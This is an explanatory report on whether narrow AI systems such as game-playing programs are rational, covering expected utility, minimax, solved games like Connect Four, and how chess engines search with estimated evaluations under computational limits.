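# Are narrow AI systems rational? Why consistent pursuit of a correct objective tends to succeed, and when it fails

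## What it means to call a program rational

A narrow AI system is a computer program that its designers build or train for one kind of task, such as playing chess, bidding in an auction or labelling photographs. Such tasks usually have a clear criterion for success, and the system's objective is to meet it. In chess the objective is to win or, failing that, to draw. Economists and philosophers have long had a theory of how an agent with an objective ought to choose, and AI researchers adopted it. In the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that chooses the action it can expect to do best by its performance measure, given its observations, prior knowledge and available actions. An agent can therefore be rational without being omniscient or successful. For example, a backgammon player who makes the right move and then loses to an unlikely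 roll of the dice has still chosen rationally.

### From a game to a decision problem

To apply the definition to a program, we have to describe its task as a decision problem. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, represents a game as a tree. Each node is a state of the game, such as a chess position, and each branch is a legal action that leads to the next state. Dice rolls and card shuffles are the moves of an extra "chance player", which follows fixed odds. When the game ends, each player receives a number called the return. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each available action. When cards are hidden, a player observes only part of what has happened, so the policy must give the same action probabilities for all histories that look the same to that player (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing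 Algorithms with Large Language Models*).

The numbers at the end of the game come from a utility function, a rule that gives better outcomes higher scores. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists value functions, reward functions and loss functions among the equivalents in AI. A loss function has the sign reversed, because the program minimizes it instead of maximizing it. The same description applies to a program that labels photographs, whose action is the label and whose loss counts the mistakes.

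When an action can lead to several outcomes, the theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. The rational action is the one with the highest total.

Suppose a program in a dice game has two legal moves. The quiet move leads to a certain draw. The bold move wins 45 times in 100, draws 15 times and loses 40 times. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The quiet move is worth 0, and the bold one is worth

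$$0.45 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.40 \times (-1) = 0.05,$$

so the program should play the bold move, though only just. Scoring the results 1, ½ and 0 instead changes the totals to 0.525 and 0.5 and leaves the choice as it was. Making a loss worse does change it. If a loss also costs the player a place in a tournament, and the designers score it −2, the bold move falls to −0.35 and the draw is better. The probabilities matter just as much. If the real chances of winning and losing are 40 and 45 in 100, the bold move is worth −0.05, and a program that works from the old estimates will follow the formula to the letter and still choose badly.

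The St Petersburg gamble, which Naudé retells, shows why rational choice is defined in terms of utility rather than money or points. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2^n$ dollars if that happens on toss $n$. Every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the expectation is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that people should weigh what the money is worth to them. If its worth grows with the logarithm of the prize, the gamble is as good as a sure four dollars. The problem disappears in a game that can only end in a win or a loss, because maximising expected utility is then the same as maximising the chance of winning.

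An opponent is harder to fit into the formula than a pair of dice, because the program isn't given the probability of each reply. In Schmid's chess example, one move wins a pawn whatever the opponent does, while another wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen to one. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the usual advice is to assume the worst reply, and so to take the pawn. Optimal play in such games means following this rule everywhere, which guarantees at least a fixed result, the value of the game, against any opponent. *StratFormer* (2026) states that in poker, such safe play may win less than it could against an opponent who keeps making the same mistakes. A claim that a move is "best" should therefore specify whether it is best against this opponent or best as a guarantee.

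### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a chess program rational could mean any of three things. The first is that the program picks the best action for its objective. The second is that its choices are consistent, so that some utility function would describe them all, whether or not the program contains such a function. The third is that the program works by computing expected values and comparing them. People often confuse these claims, which causes a lot of confusion about rational machines.

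Consistency is the weakest of the three in that it does not require an agent's probabilities to be accurate. Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms will choose "as though" maximising the expected value of a utility function. The axioms require only that the choices agree with one another. In his example, a gambler named Alice bases her roulette bets on feeling lucky, but the bets are entirely consistent with one another. They reveal wrong probabilities for where the ball will land, yet they satisfy the axioms. A chess program that always played to lose would also satisfy them.

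Economists have long discussed the gap between the optimal decision and the calculation needed to reach it. Naudé follows the economist Herbert Simon in separating substantive rationality, which concerns what an agent decides, from procedural rationality, which concerns how it decides. Economists have mostly focused on substantive rationality, but anyone who builds a program has to consider both.

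Three machines show how far the claims can come apart.

A thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its switching fits a utility function that scores a room near 20 degrees highest, although it contains no such function and computes no expectations. Whether it is also optimal depends on what the owner wants. If only the temperature matters and the boiler is strong enough, it does about as well as any device could. If the fuel bill matters too, a controller that used tomorrow's weather forecast would probably do better, though the thermostat's switching would be just as consistent as before.

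Now take a lookup table for noughts and crosses that lists a perfect move for every position. Schmid describes methods of this kind as offline: an algorithm works out the whole policy before play, and during the game the program only retrieves the stored answer. The play is optimal, and at the board there is no calculation whatever. All of it took place earlier, when somebody filled in the table. Fill the same table with random moves and the machinery stays the same while the play becomes dreadful. Oddly, one could still write down a utility function that the bad table maximises, by scoring 1 for every game in which the program follows its table and 0 for every other. So it means little to say that a program's behaviour fits *some* utility function, unless one says beforehand what sort of outcome the function may rank. (The disputed coherence theorems concern what an agent gains by being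 consistent in a more demanding sense.)

A chess program is the reverse of the good table. It calculates extensively, looking ahead through possible moves and comparing scores for the positions they lead to. But it has to stop long before most games would finish, so it uses estimates in place of the true results. The move with the highest score may not be the best move. The scores may also be inconsistent, since the same program may rate a position as winning after searching for a second and as level after searching for a minute. It can still be the best program that its machine could run in the time allowed, a standard that researchers call bounded optimality.

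Naudé is more optimistic than these examples suggest. He expects error correction to push AI systems "inevitably" towards *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, because machines can unlearn their biases more easily than people can. This looks too strong for narrow systems. Training corrects errors that lower the program's performance in the situations it meets during training, but there is no general reason to expect it to correct the rest, so how close a given system comes to perfect rationality has to be measured.

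### Yardsticks

The simplest benchmark is the random baseline, the result of choosing uniformly among the legal actions. In the dice game above, it is the average of 0 and 0.05, or 0.025. If a program reliably beats this baseline, its choices must carry some information about the objective. The comparison does not show how much better the program could have done, and beating the baseline means more in some games than in others. Where one move in thirty wins, random choice finds it about 3 per cent of the time, which is easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, random choice is already optimal because no strategy can guarantee a better result. Weak or fixed opponents also make a program look better than it is. Li and colleagues warn that testing against a static opponent risks tuning the program to that opponent's particular flaws, and in their own work they keep replacing the opponent with the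 strongest program found so far.

In small games researchers can do much better, because an exact solver can mark every move right or wrong. The share of moves marked right is easy to understand but also easy to misread. If every legal move is right in 60 of 100 test positions, a random player scores at least 60 per cent, so a program's score means little without the random player's score next to it. The share also counts a mistake that barely affects the result the same as one that loses the game.

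Regret repairs that last fault. It measures how much worse a choice did than the best available one:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the true value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing properly afterwards. In the dice game the quiet move has a regret of 0.05. It fails the oracle's test completely, and costs very little. The weak point of regret is that somebody has to know $Q$, and an average regret also depends on which positions went into the average. *RSD-Poker* (2026) adds a caution for games with hidden cards. Regret against a solver, position by position, is a different quantity from what a clever opponent could win against the strategy as a whole.

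The name for that other quantity is exploitability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount that an opponent with the best possible reply wins beyond the value of the game. For a policy $\pi$ in a two-player game where gains and losses cancel,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\pi'} u(\pi, \pi')$$

where $v$ is the result that optimal play secures, and $u(\pi, \pi')$ is what $\pi$ earns on average against an opponent who plays $\pi'$. In rock-paper-scissors $v$ is 0. Take a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to throw paper every time, which wins a half of the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Someone who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1. In games where the two seats differ, authors usually work out the loss for each seat and combine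 them, and they do not all combine them alike. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) takes the average of the two. A related figure called NashConv is the sum, and so twice as large, which matters to anyone comparing published numbers.

An exploitability of zero is a strong result because it means that no opponent can expect to gain anything by knowing the policy. A high figure is less informative. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one narrow flaw, which a particular line of play can reach every time, has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Both lose to their worst opponent, but a person would much rather have the strong one. Computing exploitability is also laborious, because finding the best reply requires going through the whole game tree. StratFormer does this for Leduc Hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards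 and 936 distinguishable situations. In large games, researchers instead train or search for an opponent that wins as much as it can. Its winnings give only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better opponent might still be found. Matches between programs do not reliably rank them either, because, as Schmid notes, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

The remaining yardstick is consistency between a program's related judgements, which we can check without a solver. A chess position and its mirror image with the colours swapped should get matching evaluations, and the estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss should add up to one. If a check fails, at least one judgement is wrong, even if nobody can say which. Passing is only weak evidence that the judgements are right, because a program that rated every position as level would pass nearly all the checks. Binmore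 describes Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded the modern theory of choice under uncertainty, using consistency this way. Savage revised his answers to a set of gambles after the economist Maurice Allais showed him in Paris that they were inconsistent.

### The thesis, and the small worlds it concerns

This report's thesis is that a system pursuing an objective does better than random choice if the objective is right, the system's estimates carry information about that objective, and the system acts on those estimates. The dice game shows why each condition matters. If the program's only objective is to avoid losing, it plays the quiet move every time and earns 0, less than the 0.025 that a coin toss would earn. If the objective is right but the estimates are noise, the program picks the bold move about half the time and only equals the coin toss. A program with good estimates does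 no better if it ignores them when choosing a move. The list omits consistency because the program that only avoids losing is perfectly consistent and still earns the least.

Some economists hold that expected utility theory ought to work best for narrow AI systems, because Savage thought the theory suited only what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs he used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives two engineering examples. A manufacturer who wants to pack twelve ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can work out the ideal can by geometry, but a company designing a flight control system cannot list everything the aircraft will meet, and there may be no optimal design.

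Naudé argues that all the narrow systems of his day operate in small worlds. Their designers restrict the data, the algorithms and the range of outcomes, which creates the conditions the theory needs. This is persuasive for board games and card games, and Binmore agrees that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". It is less persuasive for chatbots, which Naudé includes too, since nobody could list the possible outcomes of a conversation. He also suggests that worries about whether an AI system has the right goals may be less urgent in a small world. That does not follow, because an instruction to avoid losing was enough to spoil the play even in the dice game, which has only three outcomes.

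The essayist Nassim Taleb calls drawing lessons about choice from games the ludic fallacy, because life lacks the known rules and odds of a game. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, Leonard Savage's son Sam Savage (2020) grants that large worlds do not behave like small ones, but replies that paper aeroplanes still teach us about aerodynamics. He adds that knowing one and one make two does not make someone an accountant, but nobody could be an accountant without knowing it. Games seem useful here in the same limited way, since they can show which conditions a rational chooser's success depends on, but not how often those conditions hold elsewhere.

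Even among games, "small" can refer to what the rules define or to what anybody can work through. Leonard Savage gave chess as an example of a task beyond the reach of his theory. He wrote that playing it by looking before every leap was "utterly beyond our power", and he put planning a picnic in the same class. His remark is compatible with Binmore's remark about games, because Binmore's concerns the first sense and Savage's the second. A chess game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss, but far too many lines of play lead to those results to examine them all. A chess program therefore has to estimate values that a program could compute in a smaller game.

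## Connect Four: choosing by complete calculation

Connect Four is one of these smaller games. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid seven columns wide and six rows high. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to line up four of their own discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. If the grid fills up without a line of four, the game is a draw. Because there are no dice or hidden cards and no game can last longer than 42 turns, a computer can work out the true value of every position. This makes Connect Four the cleanest test of the thesis, since the program has the right objective and error-free values, and only has to use them to choose its moves.

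### Labelling the game from the end

The method is backward induction. It starts with the finished games, where the rules settle the result, and labels each one +1 if the first player has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if the second player has won. It then steps back one turn. Whoever is to move will choose the position with the label that suits them best, so the earlier position gets that label too. Repeating this step eventually gives a label to the empty board. As a formula,

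$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result} & \text{if the game is over in } s\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the first player is to move}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the second player is to move}\end{cases}$$

where $s_a$ is the position that move $a$ leads to. The alternation of maximum and minimum gives the method its other name, minimax.

The end of a tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) game is small enough to label by hand. Here X went first and moves next, and the letters mark the three empty squares.

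| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | *a* |
| O | O | *b* |
| X | O | *c* |

If X takes *a*, X completes the top row and wins, so the label is +1. If X takes *b*, which blocks O's middle row, O can take *a*, after which X fills *c* and the game is a draw, or O can take *c*, after which X takes *a* and wins. O prefers the draw, so *b* gets 0. If X takes *c*, O can draw by taking *a* or win by completing the middle row at *b*. O prefers the win, so *c* gets −1. X should take *a*, and the whole position is worth +1. Choosing at random among the three squares would earn X an average of 0 against an opponent who replies correctly.

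A program can skip some of this work. Once X has found that *a* wins, it doesn't need to examine *b* or *c*, because no result is better than a win. *Minibal* (2026) describes alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the decision, as the standard improvement on plain minimax.

Backward induction works for any finite game without chance or hidden information. As *Thresholds for Tic-Tac-Toe on Finite Affine Spaces* (2026) notes, it always gives one of three answers: the first player can force a win, the second player can, or both can force a draw. Finding out which answer holds for a particular game usually requires doing the computation.

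### A table for every position

James Allen and Victor Allis showed independently in 1988 that the first player can force a win in Connect Four. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents a table that gives the result of every position that can arise under the rules.

There are about 4.5 trillion such positions, so Böck's program handles them in sets. It describes a position with 50 yes-or-no variables and stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a branching chain of questions about those variables in which similar positions share branches. The program first works forwards from the empty grid to find every position that can occur after each number of discs, up to 42. Then it works backwards from the full grids to classify them. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If no move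 wins but at least one draws, the position is a draw. Otherwise it is lost.

The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. Earlier researchers had estimated 93 days for their own method on a larger machine. The finished table takes 89.6 GB, or roughly one bit for every six positions. The first player wins by starting in the centre column. Against the best defence, the win comes with the first player's 21st disc, which is the 41st move of the game.

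To play from the table, a program looks up the position that each legal move leads to and picks a move that leads to the best label. The table does not give the number of moves to a win, but a program that always keeps a won position must eventually win, because each disc fills one of a limited number of cells. Böck added a search that finds the fastest win or the slowest loss. No program that has learned Connect Four from practice games has this kind of guarantee.

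### What a random move costs

Böck's counts show how much the first move matters. From the first player's side, one of the seven opening moves wins, two draw and four lose, provided that both sides play perfectly afterwards. The right opening is therefore worth +1, while a random one is worth on average

$$\frac{1\times(+1)+2\times 0+4\times(-1)}{7}=-\frac{3}{7}\approx-0.43.$$

A single random choice turns a certain win into something worse than a draw.

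The second player can also give up a win with a careless first move. After two moves there are 49 possible positions, of which the first player wins 27, draws 12 and loses 10 with perfect play. All ten lost positions follow the four losing openings, which allow 28 replies in total. So a second player who replies at random to a losing opening keeps the win only 10 times in 28. If both players choose their first moves at random and then play perfectly, the first player averages 17/49, or about +0.35.

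One mistake can cancel a whole series of good moves, because a position's label already assumes that the player to move will find the best move. A good move therefore keeps the label the same and a bad one lowers it, but no move can raise it. In a won game, the first player is at +1 after one correct move and still at +1 after twenty, so the earlier moves give no protection against a later mistake. Only a mistake by the opponent can repair the damage. Suppose a player has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the win on each of 21 moves, against an opponent who never errs. The chance of keeping it to the end is $0.95^{21}$, or about 34 per cent. In real games the chance varies, since in some positions every move wins and in others only one does, but the calculation shows why a mostly correct policy can do much worse than a consistently correct one.

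Tic-tac-toe is small enough to compare whole games of random and perfect play. The American National Security Agency set the random case as a puzzle. NSA's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018) treats each game as an order in which the nine squares fill up, which gives 9! = 362,880 equally likely orders. Sixteen arrangements of the full board contain no line for either side, and each can arise in 5! × 4! = 2,880 orders, so the chance of a draw is

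$$\frac{16\times 2{,}880}{362{,}880}=\frac{8}{63}\approx 12.7\%.$$

*TICTACTOEPROBLEM*, a notebook on the Williams College website, runs through all 362,880 orders of filling the board and finds that the first player wins 58.5 per cent of the time and the second 28.8 per cent. *Zero Sum Game*, a hobbyist's web page, gives simulated results for a perfect player against a random one, with each moving first in turn.

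| First player | Second player | First wins | Second wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 58.5% | 28.8% | 12.7% |
| Perfect | Random | 97.8% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Random | Perfect | 0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Perfect | Perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect player beats the random one in 88.7 per cent of games, averaged over moving first and moving second. The page is not a scholarly source, but a reader who wrote a separate program reported 88.5 per cent over 100,000 games. The random player's 58.5 per cent in the top row reflects only the advantage of moving first.

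In *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024) report that a minimax player won 99.6 per cent of its games against a random player. They also had GPT-4o, a general language model, play first against the random player. GPT-4o could explain the optimal strategy when asked but did not reliably follow it. At its best setting, it won 92 per cent of its games and lost 6 per cent.

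### Perfect play against a weak opponent

The perfect players in these two sources won 97.8 and 99.6 per cent of their games, though neither can have played a losing move. The difference probably comes from how they chose between moves with the same label. Minimax labels all nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe 0, because each leads to a draw with best play, but they are not equally good against a random opponent. Seven of the eight possible replies to a corner opening lose, whereas only four of the replies to a centre opening do.

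A program can try for a better result than the game's value against a fallible opponent without risking a worse one. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes several ways to do this. In one, an ordinary search program chooses among the moves that the table marks as perfect. Another considers the share of moves in a position that are correct, since an opponent is more likely to make a mistake when few of them are.

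This sort of help is most useful in lost positions. After a centre opening in Connect Four, all seven of the second player's replies are labelled as losses, so minimax cannot rank them. Choosing the slowest loss, as Böck's added search does, at least gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

Minimax sometimes rejects the move that would gain more, as Hutter notes in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) gives an example from tic-tac-toe in which the optimal move leads to a draw. Another move would lose to a perfect opponent but beats this one, which has a flaw.

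A program can decide whether to try such a move by comparing expected utilities. Suppose the safe move guarantees a draw, and the risky one wins if the opponent errs, with probability $q$, and loses otherwise. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the risky move is worth $q-(1-q)=2q-1$, so it beats the draw only if the opponent errs more than half the time. The program must therefore estimate $q$, and if its estimate is too high, it may give up a guaranteed draw for a worse gamble. Minimax seems the sensible default when a program knows little about its opponent or expects a strong one.

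### What "solved" guarantees, and where tables run out

*Othello Is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of solved game. In an ultra-weakly solved game, researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position but not how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy for each side that secures this result from that position. A strong solution, like Böck's, covers every position that can arise.

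It is possible to prove that the second player in tic-tac-toe has no winning strategy without working out how either player should play. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could make any opening mark, then ignore it and follow the same strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never does harm in tic-tac-toe, so both players would win, which is impossible. The argument fails in Connect Four because a disc can harm the player who drops it by giving the opponent access to the cell above, and four of the seven opening moves do lose.

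Checkers and Othello have both been weakly solved, and both are draws. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues published the checkers proof in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), after 18 years of computing, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. Their program can get at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations, because a weak solution needs just one good move for its own side in each position and a reply to every move the opponent might make.

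Takizawa's Othello program looks up results in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses an existing program, Edax, to search to the end of the game. The proof is much newer than the one for checkers, and some people have contested it.

A weak solution guarantees only the value of the game. If the opponent blunders in a drawn game, a program can meet this guarantee by settling for a draw, even though it could now win. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a stricter standard that requires correct values wherever at least one player has made no mistake. A program that never errs would then have the true value of every position it meets, including those that follow an opponent's blunder. The paper applies the idea to standard Connect Four and to Othello on a 6 by 6 board.

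Strong solutions quickly become impractical as games grow. Adding one row to the Connect Four grid raises the number of positions 36-fold, to about 162 trillion, and Böck's program needed almost two days just to count them. Othello has around 10²⁸ positions. Even if they compressed as well as Böck's Connect Four positions did, a table for Othello would fill about 200 trillion one-terabyte disks.

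## Chess: limited search and an estimated value

Chess has far more positions than Othello, so nobody can make a table of them all. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there were roughly 10⁴³ positions and 10¹²⁰ possible games. He calculated that a machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, says the first compromise that designers of strong game programs had to make was to give up on perfect decisions. Shannon proposed that a machine should look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate the unknown result. Chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, still work this way.

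### An estimate in place of the result

The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that scores a position without playing it out. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted the opponent's total. Suppose the sides are otherwise equal, but White has an extra rook and Black has an extra bishop, an extra pawn and six more legal moves. White's score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, a slight advantage.

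A program with such a function can use the backward induction from the Connect Four section without searching to the end of the game. It looks a set number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's move) and scores each position it reaches with the evaluation function, $\hat V(s)$. If the game is already over in a position, the program uses the result instead, and a checkmate counts for more than any amount of material. It then takes maximums and minimums back to the current position, as before.

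Where the search stops can greatly affect its estimate of a position. Suppose the last half-move it examines is a queen taking a defended pawn. The evaluation function counts a pawn won, but the opponent will take the queen on the next move, so the true change is 1 − 9 = −8. Epstein describes the usual remedy, quiescence search, which follows promising positions several moves further to check whether their scores are still accurate. The search can still miss a longer plan that lies just beyond its new limit.

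An engine therefore maximises an estimate, while its objective is the result of the game. Even when the estimate is reasonable, a higher score may not mean a better result. Many engines report their scores in hundredths of a pawn, and Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that these scores are not proportional to the chance of winning. Going from two pawns down to two pawns up turns a likely loss into a likely win, but with the same gain from two pawns up to six, the position was probably won already. An engine may therefore score one move above another when both lead to the same result. For this reason, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, declined to use engine scores to decide which human moves were mistakes.

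### Alpha-beta pruning

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of positions multiplies with every half-move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this computation. In this example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program evaluates the positions from left to right and from top to bottom.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value for White |
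|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | skipped | skipped | at most −0.2 |
| C | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

Black will answer A with the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +0.3. The first reply to B holds White to −0.2. The other two replies cannot raise B's value, and A is better for White, so the program drops B without evaluating them. It evaluates all three replies to C because each leaves White with more than +0.3, and it chooses C. The program has evaluated seven positions instead of nine and chosen the same move as a full search would.

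The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with C and examined Black's strongest reply to each move first, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each, evaluating five positions in total. With $b$ moves in every position and an even depth $d$, perfect ordering cuts the number of evaluations from $b^d$ to $2b^{d/2}-1$. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a search of eight half-moves falls from 2.25 trillion positions to about three million. A well-ordered search can therefore look about twice as far ahead with the same number of evaluations.

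Alpha-beta pruning always gives the same value as the full search, but engines also use riskier shortcuts. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, note that Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, discards some moves because they look unpromising and searches others less deeply. *Chess AI* (2021) illustrates the risk with Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position. In the corrected version, the player to move can force checkmate in 30 half-moves, but Stockfish 14 did not find the winning move until it reached a nominal depth of 37, because the shortcuts had directed its search towards other branches.

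### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

Alan Turing described the same combination of search and evaluation in a 1952 paper (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Arthur Samuel used it for checkers in 1959. His program scored positions with a weighted sum of features he had chosen, such as mobility, and adjusted the weights after games against people and itself.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same design on a much larger scale. According to Epstein, its evaluation function had 8,000 terms, and its makers tuned the weights by hand using thousands of expert games. It usually searched 6 to 8 moves ahead and occasionally as many as 20. It chose its openings from a book based on more than 700,000 grandmaster games, and once five or six pieces remained, it looked up the answer in an endgame database. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996.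 Epstein reports that much of the credit for the later win went to a new team of grandmasters, who helped tune the evaluation function and the databases.

Stockfish relied on a hand-written evaluation function for years. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained on games against itself, convincingly beat Stockfish 8 (*Neural Networks for Chess*, 2022). Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which Sadmine and colleagues describe as having four layers and being optimised for speed on ordinary processors. Stockfish's developers kept the alpha-beta search.

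The current version is Stockfish 19, from September 2026. The Stockfish team trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They report a gain of up to 44 points over Stockfish 18 on Elo, chess's standard rating scale. A 44-point advantage means an expected score of about 56 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. That margin is modest in a single game, but the new version won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

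No person comes close to this level. Few people have exceeded 2800 Elo, and Anderson and colleagues note that a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score 91 per cent in games between them. The Stockfish developers say that version 18 was stronger than any human even on old hardware, and that it could search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. CCRL (2026), a team that rates engines from their games against one another, put Stockfish 18 at 4103 on its list for Fischer Random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Engine and human ratings come from separate pools of games, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

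### The best program for the machine

By the standard of perfect rationality, an engine ought to play a move with the best true value in every position. Every engine falls short of this, and the standard says nothing about how a designer should spend the available time. Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s that a theory of choice should take account of limits on knowledge and calculation, and that people often settle for an option that is good enough. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave an exact version for machines. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same task:

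$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,P_M} U(p,M,E)$$

Here $P_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $E$ is the task, including any clock, and $U$ is the average utility of the results when $M$ runs $p$.

This suits chess because an engine's designer has to trade the quality of evaluations against their number. Fluri and colleagues measured this trade-off by adjusting Stockfish 15.1 to score evenly against Leela. Leela evaluated 400 positions per move with a large, slow network. To match it, Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move with its small network and about 4.1 million with its old hand-written function. A perfectly rational player would already know the true value of every position, so it would have no reason to prefer any of these designs. On a real machine, the best design depends on the processor and the time limit.

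Bounded optimality also applies to the program as a whole, not to each move. The shortcuts that delayed Stockfish in Plaskett's Puzzle may well be right, because they can gain more points by saving time in ordinary positions than they lose in rare ones. An engine with no shortcuts would probably not find the checkmate either, since a full search of 30 half-moves would take far too long.

Showing that an engine is not bounded-optimal is much easier than showing that it is. If Stockfish 19 beats Stockfish 18 on the same computer, then Stockfish 18 was not the best program for that computer, and a later version will probably beat Stockfish 19 too. Russell and Subramanian also proposed a looser standard, under which a program passes if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program on the original machine. The Stockfish team announced that version 17 can analyse games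 at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality, which is a rough example of such a factor.

### How much a wrong value costs

An engine that acts on estimates will sometimes choose wrongly, but there is a limit to the damage if the estimates are close. Suppose that every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Let $a^*$ be the best move and $a$ the move with the highest estimate. Then

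$$V(a)\;\ge\;\hat V(a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat V(a^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(a^*)-2\varepsilon,$$

so the choice costs at most $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case the program underrates the best move by $\varepsilon$ and overrates a worse one by the same amount. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for instance, it might rate moves worth 0.6 and 0.4 both at 0.5, and choose the wrong one. Looking ahead does not weaken the guarantee, because taking maximums and minimums of numbers that are each within $\varepsilon$ of the truth gives a result within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Losses can add up over a game, to at most $2n\varepsilon$ after $n$ moves.

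In chess, true values can only be +1, 0 or −1, so a mistake lowers the engine's true value by at least one point. If an engine's estimates on that scale were always within less than half a point of the truth, the bound would be below one, and the engine would play perfectly. Any engine that makes mistakes must therefore be wrong by half a point or more in at least one position.

Large errors do not always lead to mistakes, however, since only the order of the moves matters. An evaluation that overrated every move by the same amount would not change which move the program chose. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes an AlphaZero program that played optimally in a game small enough for the researchers to check every position. Many of its value estimates were still badly wrong, especially in positions it had rarely or never met in training.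 In some of these positions, its network picked the winning move while predicting a loss. This can happen because AlphaZero's network has a separate output that suggests moves, which can be right when the value is wrong.

The bound does not establish whether deeper search improves the choice. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games deeper search makes the choice worse, contrary to what most programmers had assumed. Researchers call this search pathology. To see how it can happen, suppose that every position has two moves, every won position has exactly one winning move, and the evaluation function has a 10 per cent chance of mislabelling each position, independently of the others.

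In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, so a search of one half-move labels the position correctly only if it judges both correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, so the error rises from 10 to 19 per cent. In a won position, the search errs only if it misjudges the winning move and judges the other one correctly, so the error falls slightly, to 9 per cent. The rise outweighs the fall as the search goes deeper. Both kinds of position have an error of about 17 per cent after two half-moves and 26 or 27 per cent after four, so the program does more work to reach decisions that are closer to chance.

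Nau demonstrated the effect in a game devised by Judea Pearl. The players take turns splitting a board of random ones and zeros and discarding half of it, until the last square decides the winner. The values of nearby positions in that game are only weakly related. When Nau changed the game so that nearby positions had similar values, the pathology disappeared. Chess is much more like the changed game, since a player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most sequences of sensible moves.

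Chess also has features that make evaluations more reliable further down the tree. Many bad moves lose quickly, so a deeper search often reaches a checkmate or a decisive capture, where little guesswork remains. Pearl argued that such early endings could prevent pathology. Quiescence search also helps, because it avoids evaluating positions in the middle of an exchange. These points don't prove that deeper search helps in every chess position.

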